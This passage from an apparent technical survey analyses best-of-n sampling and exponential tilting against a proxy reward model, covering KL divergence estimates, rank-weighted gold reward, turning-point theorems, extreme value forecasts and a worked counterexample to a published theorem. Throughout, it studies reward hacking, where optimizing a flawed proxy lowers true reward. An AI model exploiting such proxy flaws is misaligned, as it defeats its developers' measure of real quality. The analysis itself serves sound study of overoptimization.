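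In the example with two responses, K̂ at n = 4 is 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64. The example with five responses shows why a developer should average K̂ over many runs. At n = 1,000, about one run in ten returns the rare best response and gives an estimate of 5.9 nats, while the other runs give 1.4. The average is 1.8, which matches the true value to one decimal place.

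Beirami and colleagues proved some properties of the estimator but not the most important one:

- **Proved:** every single estimate lies between zero and the usual formula.
- **Proved:** with θ in place of q, the expression is never below the true K.
- **Conjectured:** the expected value of K̂ is never below the true K. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests supported this.

A developer who needs a proven upper bound can average ln(s/q) instead. The expected value of this average is never below the true K, but it is almost one nat too high when every response is improbable, which is when the usual formula works well.

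The researchers also tried the estimator on Gemma 2, Google's open 9-billion-parameter language model, using four selected prompts. For the two prompts with the least varied answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the usual formula was clearly too high by n ≈ 20, and the estimator was much closer to a tighter bound. The reward was the response's own log-probability under the reference policy. Best-of-n therefore selected the most likely of the n responses, which makes θ as large as possible and is the worst case for the formula. A second test, which rewarded short responses, gave similar results. The formula's error on the same prompts would be smaller with a reward model that gives higher scores to long, unusual answers.

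Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) defend the formula as an approximation in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. They argue that the true K almost equals the upper bound because language models have very many possible responses, each very improbable. This assumption is reasonable for essays and conversations, but not for one-word answers, multiple-choice questions or translations of short sentences. Sampling at a low temperature also increases the error because it makes likely tokens even more likely.

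### What changes in published curves

The correction moves best-of-n points to the left in a plot of reward against K. It doesn't change the measured rewards or the number of samples at which gold reward peaks.

Beirami and colleagues conclude that, at any given KL divergence, the proxy reward or win rate of best-of-n is at least as high as published curves show, including those by Gao and colleagues. The correction does not affect the PPO points, because researchers estimate the KL divergence of a trained policy from its own outputs. It therefore strengthens the finding by Stiennon and colleagues that PPO moves further from the reference policy than best-of-n does for the same reward.

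This conclusion holds for quantities that keep rising with n, but not for gold reward after its peak. If the points move left, the peak and the decline move left too, so gold reward at a given K past the peak may be lower than the plot shows. The coefficients in the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, R(d) = d(α − βd), would also change. If the true d were 10% smaller at every point, α would be 11% larger and β 23% larger.

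Averaging over many prompts can hide large errors on some of them. Suppose a quarter of the prompts have only two equally likely answers and the rest have long, varied answers. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats for every prompt, but the true average is 4.6. Researchers can avoid this by plotting reward against n, which they know exactly, or by estimating K separately for each prompt.

The correction does not mean that best-of-n works better when a model has few possible responses. Combining the two continuous formulas to eliminate n gives a relation between K and the win rate W:

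K = ln( W/(1−W) ) + 1/W − 2

Beirami and colleagues conjecture that, for any reference policy, best-of-n never achieves a higher win rate at a given K than this curve. The example with two responses is consistent with this, since its win rate at 0.69 nats is 75%, while the continuous curve gives 81%. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch showed that the continuous curve is close to the best win rate any policy can achieve at the same K.

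## True reward under best-of-n as a weighted average over score ranks

The rank density n·u^(n−1), which gave the KL divergence and win rate of best-of-n, also gives its average gold reward, V(n). Suppose again that no two responses have the same proxy score. Selection depends only on the proxy score, so the selected responses of rank u still have a mean gold reward of Q(u). Weighting these means by the rank density gives

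V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

The identity is exact for any bounded gold reward, whatever the relationship between S and R. If Q has a constant value q between ranks a and b, that interval contributes q(bⁿ − aⁿ) to the integral. If Q(u) = u, the integral is n/(n+1), which is the win rate.

A matching formula applies to a finite pool of m scored responses. Best-of-n without replacement returns the response ranked j-th from the bottom with probability C(j−1, n−1)/C(m, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the five rice responses and n = 2, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which gives the earlier average of 3.4.

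### Only the ranking matters, and mostly its top

The identity depends on the scores only through their ranks. Doubling, cubing or exponentiating every proxy score changes the score distribution, sometimes drastically, but leaves V(n) the same. (Exponential tilting lacks this property because it uses the scores themselves.) A developer therefore cannot predict from the distribution of S alone whether gold reward will fall under best-of-n.

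An experiment in *Whether or Where?* is consistent with this. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where capping n would raise correctness on held-out data. The spread of the highest proxy scores predicted this no better than chance. The average correctness of the top-scoring eighth of responses, compared with the overall average, was an excellent predictor, but so was ordinary ranking accuracy over all responses. In these data, the reward models that failed on the top-scoring responses also ranked the other responses poorly.

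As n grows, the weight moves to the top of the ranking. About 63% of selected responses then come from the top 1/n of ranks, and about 95% come from the top 3/n. As n goes to infinity, V(n) approaches the value of Q at the top rank.

When gold reward is simply right or wrong, Q is determined by the verifier's ROC curve and the language model's accuracy without selection. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers the verifier accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as the acceptance threshold varies. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of best-of-n on a given question depends only on this curve and the accuracy without selection, which is consistent with the identity. The slope of the curve at each threshold is the factor by which a score at that level multiplies the odds that an answer is correct. If 30% of answers are correct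 and the slope at the strictest thresholds is 20, accuracy approaches 90% as n grows. If the slope there is 1, accuracy returns to 30%, even if the verifier separates correct from wrong answers well at lower scores.

### The value of one more sample

Suppose best-of-n has already chosen a response and we draw one more. The new response matters only if it scores higher than the current one, and the expected gold reward then changes by the difference in Q between the two ranks. That difference is the sum of all the small rises and falls of Q between them. The new draw jumps over a given rank u if the current response is below it, which has probability uⁿ, and the new one is above it, which has probability 1 − u. Therefore

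V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) · Q′(u) du

where Q′ is the slope of the calibration curve. (If Q has jumps, each jump contributes its height times uⁿ(1 − u).)

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n+1) and covers a range of ranks about 1/n wide. Whether the hundredth sample helps or hurts therefore depends mainly on whether Q rises or falls around rank 0.99. The total weight is only 1/((n+1)(n+2)). If Q rises linearly from 0 to 1, the second sample adds 0.17 to gold reward, the tenth adds 0.009 and the hundredth adds 0.0001.

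For n = 1, the formula reduces to twice the covariance between R and u. Best-of-2 therefore beats a single sample exactly when gold reward is positively correlated with proxy rank. This correlation does not determine what happens at larger n, because the formula weights the ranks differently there.

### Why best-of-n cannot add turning points

The gold-reward curve V(n) can have fewer turning points than the calibration curve Q(u), but never more. Gui and colleagues proved this shape theorem in October 2026 for any Q whose total rise and fall is finite. If Q never falls, more samples never reduce gold reward. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) either does the same or falls from the start. If the two curves have the same number of turning points, they rise and fall in the same order.

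The proof relies on Descartes' rule of signs, by which a polynomial cannot have more positive roots than there are sign changes in its list of coefficients. For example, the nonzero coefficients of x³ − 7x + 6 have the signs +, −, +, which change twice, and the polynomial has two positive roots, 1 and 2.

To apply the rule, substitute u = e^(−t) in the formula for one more sample. It becomes

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−nt) · g(t) dt, where g(t) = e^(−t)(1 − e^(−t)) · Q′(e^(−t))

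This integral is a Laplace transform, and it resembles a polynomial. With x = e^(−n), the factor e^(−nt) is x^t, so g(t) acts as the coefficient of x^t, where t can be any positive number, not just a whole number. The sign of g(t) is the sign of Q′, so the coefficients change sign once for every turning point of Q. By the rule, the integral has at most as many zeros in n as Q has turning points. V(n) can turn only where the value of one more sample changes sign, so it also has at most as many turning points as Q.

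The rule for integrals can be proved by induction on k, the number of sign changes in Q′. If k = 0, the integrand has the same sign everywhere, so the integral is never zero. Otherwise, let c be the rank of the last sign change, treat n as a continuous variable, and divide the integral by cⁿ, which doesn't move its zeros. Differentiating with respect to n then multiplies the integrand by ln(u/c), which is negative below c and positive above it. This removes the sign change at c and leaves the other k − 1. By the induction hypothesis, the derivative has at most k − 1 zeros. The integral therefore has at most k, because the derivative of a smooth function must be zero somewhere between any two zeros of the function.

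Gui and colleagues also proved the theorem for finite pools, so every turn in a measured curve has a matching turn in the average gold reward by rank in the same pool. For example, in the mathematics experiment where correctness fell by 6 percentage points, the reward model's top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average when its input included the question, but 3.1 points less often than average when the question was removed. The missing information was probably not the only cause, because replacing the question with a fixed placeholder in the usual chat format left the top 1% better than average and produced no clear decline.

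### The claim that gold reward has at most one peak or trough

An earlier, stronger theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states that gold reward under best-of-n is either monotone or has exactly one interior extremum, provided gold reward is bounded and non-negative. If that were true, a developer who had found a peak could be sure that no higher peak existed at larger n.

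For this theorem, the appendix adds only one condition on the gold reward, that it is not zero everywhere, and nothing else restricts the shape of Q. The remaining conditions are on the selection method, which must shift probability towards higher ranks in a regular way as optimization gets stronger. The paper shows that best-of-n meets these conditions.

The following calibration curve satisfies every condition. Let Q = 1 for ranks from 0.4 to 0.7 and again from 0.98 to 1, and let Q = 0 elsewhere. Mediocre and top-scoring responses are then good, while those in between are bad. The identity gives

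V(n) = (0.7ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ) + (1 − 0.98ⁿ)

| n | From ranks 0.4–0.7 | From ranks 0.98–1 | V(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Gold reward peaks at n = 2, reaches its lowest point at n = 8 and then climbs far above the first peak. It has two interior extrema, so the theorem is false as stated. Replacing the jumps in Q with steep slopes would barely change the numbers, so the jumps don't cause the failure. The shape theorem, by contrast, is consistent with the example. Q turns down after the first hump and up again before the second, so the shape theorem allows V(n) to turn twice.

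The proof misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin, under which averaging a function with one sign change gives a function of n with at most one sign change. The derivative of V(n) is the average, over selected responses, of Q(u) · (1/n + ln u). Since Q is never negative, this product changes sign at most once as the rank u increases, from negative to positive. But the theorem requires the same function at every n, and here the sign change is at u = e^(−1/n), which moves from 0.37 at n = 1 to 0.90 at n = 10. The theorem also preserves the order of the signs, so if it applied, gold reward could fall and then rise, but it could never show the rise and then fall that the paper set out to explain.

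By the shape theorem, the claim is true if Q has at most one turning point. The synthetic experiment by Khalaf and colleagues met this condition. They took 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the proxy equal to the gold reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where gold reward fell as the proxy score rose. Q then had a single peak, and so did the measured curve. The condition also matters for their tuning method, HedgeTune, which looks for the n at which the derivative is zero. The two-hump example has two such points, one near the first peak and the other near the minimum.

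Gui and colleagues note that averaging over prompts can create a second turning point even if the curve for each prompt has at most one. Suppose that for half of the prompts only ranks 0.4 to 0.7 are good, and for the other half only the top 2% are. Gold reward rises and then falls on the first half of the prompts and always rises on the second. The average is half of the two-hump curve, so it has the same two turning points. A published average with several turning points therefore does not show that the curve for any individual prompt has several, and an average with one may include prompts on which gold reward never falls.

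### Four scenarios

Khalaf and colleagues name the four curve shapes listed at the start and link each to the slope of Q at its two ends:

| Scenario | Gold reward as n grows | Slope of Q at rank 0 | Slope of Q at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises throughout | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Reward hacking | rises, then falls | positive | negative |
| Reward grokking | falls, then rises | negative | positive |
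| Immediate decline | falls throughout | zero or negative | zero or negative |

The slopes do not reliably distinguish the four shapes. The two-hump example has zero slope at both ends, so it meets the conditions of both the first and last rows but behaves like neither. The slope at rank 0 is unreliable even when Q has a single peak. The derivation assumes that the weakest optimization selects responses near rank 0, but the weakest setting of best-of-n is n = 1, which selects from all ranks equally. If Q rises from 0 to 1 by rank 0.1 and then falls steadily back to 0, the table predicts that gold reward will rise and then fall, but it drops from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2 and continues to fall.

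When the calibration curve Q has at most one turning point, the initial direction of gold reward as n increases depends on how V(2) compares with V(1), rather than on the slope of Q at rank 0. If Q rises and then falls, gold reward rises at first when best-of-2 beats a single sample, and otherwise never rises. If Q falls and then rises, gold reward falls at first when best-of-2 is worse than a single sample, and otherwise never falls.

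Gui and colleagues found both harmful scenarios on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three other reward models, correctness was highest at n = 1 and was 7.6 to 17.1 points lower at n = 32. With all four models, programs in the top-scoring eighth were correct less often than average.

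### Defects in the highest ranks

A flaw that affects only the very highest scores has little effect until n is large. Suppose two calibration curves are identical except in the top fraction δ of ranks, and gold reward ranges over an interval of width w. Best-of-n selects from the top δ with probability 1 − (1−δ)ⁿ, and otherwise the two curves give the same result. Their values of V(n) therefore differ by at most

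w · (1 − (1−δ)ⁿ) ≤ w · n · δ

Gui and colleagues call this the invisible-tail bound. The difference reaches the first limit if the two curves differ by the full width w throughout the top δ. Suppose a reward model favors wrong answers only in the top 0.1% of its score ranks. This flaw can reduce correctness by at most 3 percentage points at n = 32, 23 points at n = 256, and 63 points at n = 1,000, which is 1/δ.

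The transition is gradual, and a small effect can reverse the curve's direction. In the two-hump example, the upper hump covers the top 2% of ranks, so 1/δ is 50, but gold reward starts to recover at n = 8. By then the lower hump contributes so little that even the upper hump's small contribution makes gold reward rise.

The same arithmetic applies to a checker that passes or fails each answer. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), if the checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and the system returns a random accepted answer from n samples, the system's success rate is at most n·f lower than with a checker that accepts the same correct answers but no wrong ones. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 can look almost perfect in a test with ten samples but fail badly with several thousand.

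A rising curve therefore does not rule out a later decline. For any measured curve, Gui and colleagues construct an alternative Q that differs only in a tiny top fraction of ranks, where it equals the overall average. This barely changes V(n) over the measured range, but V(n) eventually returns to the level of random selection as n grows. With a pool of 256 responses and correctness as the gold reward, a defect in the top 1/25,600 of ranks changes each point on the curve by at most one percentage point.

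Dorner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for rejection sampling, the rewind-and-repeat procedure described earlier. When it uses B draws on average, its accuracy is the average of Q over the top 1/B of ranks. Even if accuracy is known exactly for every average up to B draws, the shape of Q within that top 1/B remains unknown, so accuracy could still end at 0 or at 1 as draws increase. If Q is known never to fall, accuracy cannot decline, but it could still stay where it is or rise to 1. Dorner and colleagues also proved that the accuracy of best-of-n at small n cannot predict its accuracy at large n. On one grade-school mathematics question, two verifiers gave almost the same accuracy with few samples but very different accuracy with many.

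Estimating Q at larger n therefore requires either larger labelled pools or assumptions about the joint distribution of S and R in the tail. The size of extreme errors there determines whether Q eventually falls.

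## How the highest proxy score grows with the number of samples

Extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest of many random draws, describes how high the winning score in best-of-n is likely to be. Ranks were enough to work out the KL divergence, the win rate and gold reward, but the highest score also depends on how the scores are distributed, especially on how quickly high scores become rare in the upper tail.

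### Three limit laws

Let F(x) be the probability that a single response has a proxy score of at most x. The highest score among n responses is then at most x with probability F(x)ⁿ. This distribution shifts upwards as n grows, so it has a useful limit only after we rescale the maximum by subtracting a typical value and dividing by a typical spread, both of which depend on n. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, any non-trivial limit of the rescaled maximum belongs to one of three families, named after Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull.

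All three follow from the fact that (1 − c/n)ⁿ approaches e^(−c) as n grows.

For the Gumbel law, *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) writes the tail as P(S > x) = e^(−f(x)), where f is an increasing function. The typical maximum x_n is the score that one response in n exceeds, so f(x_n) = ln n. Close to x_n, f is nearly a straight line, so at x = x_n + t/f′(x_n) it is about ln n + t. A single response exceeds this score with probability e^(−t)/n, and therefore

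P(highest score ≤ x) ≈ (1 − e^(−t)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−t))

If the tail follows a power law, P(S > x) = x^(−a), f curves too much for the straight-line approximation, so we compute the limit directly. A single response scores above n^(1/a)·t with probability t^(−a)/n, so the probability that none of the n responses does tends to exp(−t^(−a)), the Fréchet law. If scores have a ceiling c, and a response scores within y of c with probability y^a, then setting y = n^(−1/a)·t makes the probability that no response scores within y of c tend to exp(−t^a), the Weibull law.

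The expected highest score grows at very different rates:

| Distribution of S | Limit law | Growth | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Weibull | gap to the ceiling shrinks as 1/n | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Gumbel | √(2 ln n) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Gumbel | ln n | 2.93 | 5.19 | 7.49 |
| Power law, P(S > x) = x⁻³ | Fréchet | n^(1/3) | 2.95 | 6.29 | 13.5 |

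The Gumbel law is the limit law for the highest score under a wide range of tails, including some heavy ones, such as those of lognormal scores, whose logarithms are normal. The limit law alone therefore doesn't determine how fast the highest score grows.

None of the three laws holds for a language model as n goes to infinity, because best-of-n eventually returns the model's highest-scoring response almost every time. The theory is an approximation for smaller n, where new samples still regularly exceed the previous highest score.

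### Normally distributed scores

For a standard normal score, the probability of exceeding a high value x is about φ(x)/x, where φ is the normal density. Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

x² + 2 ln x + ln 2π = 2 ln n

To a first approximation x is √(2 ln n). Putting this value into the small term 2 ln x gives a better one:

x_n ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n))

The spread of the maximum is about 1/√(2 ln n), and the Gumbel distribution has a mean of 0.577, so the expected maximum is approximately x_n + 0.577/√(2 ln n). The last column of the table shows this Gumbel approximation.

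| n | Exact expected maximum | √(2 ln n) | √(2K) | Gumbel approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.67 | 1.63 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.63 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.69 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.44 | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 4.05 | 3.87 |

The common approximation √(2 ln n) overestimates the expected maximum by 39% at n = 10 and by 15% at n = 1,000. Replacing ln n with K reduces these errors to 9% and 6%. The expected maximum grows so slowly that raising it from 3.24 to 4.24 standard deviations takes about 50 times as many samples.

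√(2K) is always too high because it is a ceiling, as a proof by Aouad and colleagues shows. For any function g of the response, the average of g under the optimized policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^g under the reference policy. Take g = t(S − μ), where μ is the mean score, σ its standard deviation and t any positive number. For a normal score, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

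gain in average score ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues state this upper bound for gold reward, but it holds for any normally distributed score and any optimization method. Best-of-n reaches 92% of the bound at n = 10 and 94% at n = 1,000.

### Why proxy reward is nearly linear in √K

If scores are normal, the expected proxy score under best-of-n is therefore close to μ + σ√2·d, which is linear in d = √K. Gao and colleagues measured roughly this relationship.

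*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported a similar line for reinforcement learning and explained it differently. A small change to the policy alters average reward in proportion to the size of the change and K in proportion to its square, so reward grows with √K whatever the score distribution. That argument cannot explain the line for best-of-n at n = 1,000, where the change is large because the top responses become almost 1,000 times as likely. The paper also suggested that the line might be an upper bound on the reward that training can reach at a given K. This is true for normally distributed scores, and the slope of the bound is σ√2.

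The small bend in the measured best-of-n curve is harder to explain. The curve flattens as d increases, whereas exactly normal scores would make it steepen slightly. For normal scores, the expected maximum rises by 1.30 standard deviations per unit of d between n = 1 and n = 10, 1.35 between 10 and 100, and 1.39 between 100 and 1,000. Differences between prompts in the mean and spread of these scores cannot reverse this, because an average of curves that steepen also steepens.

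At least three departures from normality could produce the concavity:

- The upper tail could be thinner than normal. If P(S > x) falls as exp(−x^p), the highest score grows as (ln n)^(1/p), or roughly d^(2/p), which is concave when p is greater than 2.
- Scores could form two clusters. Suppose half of the responses have scores centred on 0 and half on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first few samples are enough to find the upper cluster, and further gains come only from its tail. The expected maximum rises by 2.6 per unit of d up to n = 10 but by only 1.6 between 10 and 100.
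- On prompts with few distinct answers, the highest score stops rising while the formula for K keeps growing, which stretches the right-hand side of the plot.

The riddle "What is full of holes but holds water?" is an extreme case of flattening. Its highest proxy score rose from −0.19 to 0.90 over the first 100 samples but had reached only 0.95 by sample 30,000. However, a single series of draws is too noisy to distinguish between these explanations.

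Heavier tails would bend the curve upwards, and much more strongly. For large n, ln n is about K + 1, so exponential scores have an expected maximum of about K + 1.6, which is linear in K and quadratic in d. The slope against d would more than double between the first tenfold increase in n and the third. For a power law with exponent a, the maximum grows as e^(K/a). Gao and colleagues found nearly straight curves, which is some evidence that their proxy scores had no such tails, at least on average and within the range they sampled.

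### Slow convergence and small n

The distribution of the maximum of n normal draws converges to the Gumbel law slowly, at a rate logarithmic in n, according to *Accurately approximating extreme value statistics* (Zarfaty, Barkai and Kessler, 2020). An error proportional to 1/ln n shrinks only threefold between n = 10 and n = 1,000. Zarfaty et al. propose corrections that make the Gumbel law usable at finite n, including series for its location and width and a transformation of the original variable.

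In the table above, the Gumbel approximation is too high by 12% at n = 4, 6% at n = 10, 3% at n = 32 and 2% at n = 100. At small n, the result also depends on arbitrary choices. For example, using 1/x_n for the spread instead of 1/√(2 ln n) is equally correct in the limit. This change raises the estimate from 1.63 to 1.79 at n = 10, but only from 3.27 to 3.30 at n = 1,000.

When n is small, the highest score also depends on more than the tail of the distribution. At n = 10, there is a 35% chance that none of the responses comes from the top 10%. The chance falls to 3% at n = 32 and is negligible at n = 100. A forecast based only on the top 10% can therefore be poor at n = 10, even if it describes that part of the distribution perfectly.

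The limit law is seldom needed when n is below 100. The expected highest score is the average of the score at each rank u, weighted by the density n·u^(n−1), and a computer can evaluate this integral for any assumed distribution. With a pool of scored responses, one can instead average the highest score over subsets of size n, without assuming a distribution. Extreme value theory becomes useful when n is larger than the pool.

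### Forecasts from a few samples

Several recent papers, including *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025), apply the theory to language models. Faria and Smith model the scores for each prompt as a mixture of two normal distributions. For large n, the maximum comes from the component with the larger variance, so they apply the Gumbel formula to that component alone and replace n with n times the component's share of the responses. They report that the Gumbel law closely fits the distribution of the maximum when n is 32 or more. That comparison used 10,000 simulated trials with draws from a single normal distribution, so it tests the approximation but not whether reward scores follow the assumed mixture.

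*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the same approximation separately to correct and incorrect answers, which compete for the highest score. It puts the approximation's average deviation at about 3–4% for normally distributed scores when n = 32. Yano et al. consider the approximation unreliable for very small budgets, so their early-stopping rule always draws at least 32 samples.

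The most direct forecasting method comes from Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. It predicts the expected highest score among n responses from a much smaller number m of scored responses:

1. Keep the top 10% of the m scores and calculate their mean and variance.
2. Find the normal distribution whose own top 10% has this mean and variance. Call its mean μ̂ and its standard deviation σ̂.
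3. Predict μ̂ + σ̂·E(n), where E(n) is the exact expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

The method uses E(n) itself, so the slow convergence of the Gumbel law does not affect it. The lower 80% of the distribution can have any shape, provided the upper tail is normal. In two examples with 5,000 responses each, a normal curve fitted to the top 20% of scores had R² values of 0.996 and 0.999, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for a normal curve fitted to all the scores.

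If the tail assumption holds, the forecast error is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(ln n / m), plus a term that shrinks exponentially with n. The theorem doesn't give the constant, so it shows how the error scales but not how large it is. The sample sizes in the experiments suggest the error could be considerable. Li and colleagues used m = 20 for a total budget of 100 responses and m = 65 for a budget of 1,000, so the top 10% contained only two to seven scores. For n = 1,000, the forecast is about 1.5σ̂ above the mean of those top scores. If σ̂ is 30% too high, the forecast rises by almost half a standard deviation.

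Rough forecasts can still be good enough to rank options. Li and colleagues generated several 100-token openings for each problem, sampled a few continuations of each, and used the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest forecast. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 1,000 responses per problem, the highest reward-model scores on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition added up to 120.2, compared with 92.9 for ordinary best-of-n. With 500 responses, the total was 91.2 when the opening was chosen by forecast and 61.5 when it was chosen by average score.

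Any such forecast also depends on the tail keeping its shape beyond the observed scores. Suppose scores are standard normal up to the top 1%, which begins at 2.33. If the normal curve continues, one response in 10,000 scores above 3.72. If the share of responses above a given score instead falls exponentially from 2.33, at the normal curve's rate at that point, the corresponding score is 4.05. A pool of 100 responses contains on average one score above 2.33, which is too few to tell the two tails apart.

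### From proxy score to gold reward

The average gold reward from best-of-n depends on both the highest proxy score and how gold reward R varies with proxy score S. Suppose proxy scores are standard normal. If the mean gold reward of responses with proxy score S is S/2, best-of-n gives an average gold reward of 0.77 at n = 10, 1.25 at n = 100 and 1.62 at n = 1,000. If that mean is instead S − S²/4, the averages are 0.86, 0.89 and 0.58. The highest proxy score grows the same way in both cases, but in the second case gold reward falls between n = 100 and n = 1,000.

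Aouad and colleagues add an assumption that rules out a decline in gold reward. In the construction that shows how much reward is achievable, a response's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the comparison data. The average gains in S and R are then equal at any optimization strength.

Their model also explains why peak gold reward grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. If gold rewards are independent and normal, even perfect use of the data can do little better than picking the best of 2pM draws, so the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where σ is now the standard deviation of R. Together with the KL bound, this limit means gold reward can grow as √K at first but must level off once K reaches about ln(pM).

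## Exponential tilting: the ideal policy at a given KL budget

At a given KL divergence, no policy has a higher average proxy reward than the exponentially tilted policy. It assigns each response y the probability

p_λ(y) = p₀(y) · exp(λS(y)) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p₀(y) exp(λS(y))

The *normalizing constant* Z(λ) makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula is simple enough that we can calculate exactly when more optimization starts to reduce gold reward.

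### Why tilting is optimal

Let p be any other policy, with KL divergence K from the reference policy. The logarithm of p_λ(y) is ln p₀(y) + λS(y) − ln Z(λ). Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence between p and p_λ gives

KL(p ‖ p_λ) = K − λ · (average S under p) + ln Z(λ)

and therefore

average S − K/λ = [ln Z(λ) − KL(p ‖ p_λ)] / λ

The left-hand side is the objective of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Only KL(p ‖ p_λ) on the right-hand side depends on p, and it is zero for the tilted policy and positive for every other policy. The tilted policy is therefore the unique maximizer. No policy with the same K or less has a higher average S, because such a policy would have a higher objective.

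*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this in much the same way and adds a corollary. If a policy uses no more KL than p_λ, and its average proxy score is within *a* of the maximum for that budget, its KL divergence from p_λ is at most λ*a*. So unless λ is large, a nearly optimal policy must be close to p_λ.

When the budget applies to the average KL over many prompts, the optimal policy uses the same λ for all of them. Its KL is then larger on prompts whose responses differ widely in score. Best-of-n, by contrast, has about the same KL on every prompt with long, varied responses.

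### How the averages change with tilt strength

Let E_λ be the average under the tilted policy. The derivative of ln Z(λ) is E_λ[S], an identity that *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) also uses. As λ increases, the probability of a response therefore grows at the relative rate S(y) − E_λ[S], so responses that score above the current average become more common and those below it rarer.

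The average of any quantity g then changes at the rate E_λ[g · (S − E_λ[S])], which is the covariance of g and S. Taking g = S and g = R gives the first two of these formulas:

- d E_λ[S] / dλ = Var(S)
- d E_λ[R] / dλ = Cov(R, S)
- dK / dλ = λ Var(S)

The third follows from K = λE_λ[S] − ln Z(λ), whose derivative is E_λ[S] + λVar(S) − E_λ[S]. The variances and covariance are those of the tilted policy at the current λ, so they change as optimization proceeds.

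Gold reward rises while Cov(R, S) is positive, falls while it is negative, and turns exactly where it changes sign. Since R = S − ε,

Cov(R, S) = Var(S) − Cov(ε, S)

Gold reward therefore falls when, among the responses the tilted policy now produces, the error rises on average by more than one point for each one-point increase in S. At λ = 0 these are the reference policy's own responses, so a positive correlation between S and R among them guarantees that a small tilt raises gold reward, but not that a large one does.

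Over many prompts, the derivative of gold reward is the average of the covariances within each prompt. A reward model that scores responses only by how easy the prompt is may correlate highly with gold reward overall, but optimizing against it does not increase gold reward.

The rule of signs used earlier for best-of-n also limits the number of turning points in gold reward here. If the mean gold reward at score S rises and then falls as S increases, gold reward under tilting has at most one peak.

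### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference policy has three possible responses to a question:

- a vague answer, with probability 64%, S = 0 and R = 0
- a good answer, with probability 32%, S = 1 and R = 1
- a confident wrong answer, with probability 4%, S = 2 and R = −1

Tilting multiplies their probabilities by 1, e^λ and e^(2λ), before rescaling.

| λ | Vague | Good | Wrong | Average S | Average R | Cov(R, S) | K (nats) |
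|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0 |
| ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.10 |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| ln 8 ≈ 2.08 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 1.33 | 0.00 | −0.44 | 1.02 |

At first, most of the probability taken from the vague answer goes to the good one, which starts out eight times as common as the wrong one. Each doubling of e^λ halves the ratio of good to wrong answers. Gold reward peaks at λ = ln 2, where Var(S) and Cov(ε, S) are both 0.44. At that point, the wrong answer is already almost three times as common as in the reference policy. As λ increases further, gold reward approaches −1 and K approaches ln 25 ≈ 3.2 nats.

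### A ceiling on the gain in gold reward

The earlier bound for normal scores, σ√(2K), extends to any gold reward with tails no heavier than normal ones. The same argument gives, for every policy and every t > 0,

gain in average R ≤ K/t + (1/t) · ln E₀[exp(t(R − R̄))]

where E₀ is an average under the reference policy and R̄ is its mean gold reward. Gold reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, which is its value for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best choice of t then gives

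gain in average R ≤ σ√(2K)

as Mroueh showed. For example, a gold reward that is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2 at most, so a policy that moves 0.1 nats can raise accuracy by at most 22 percentage points.

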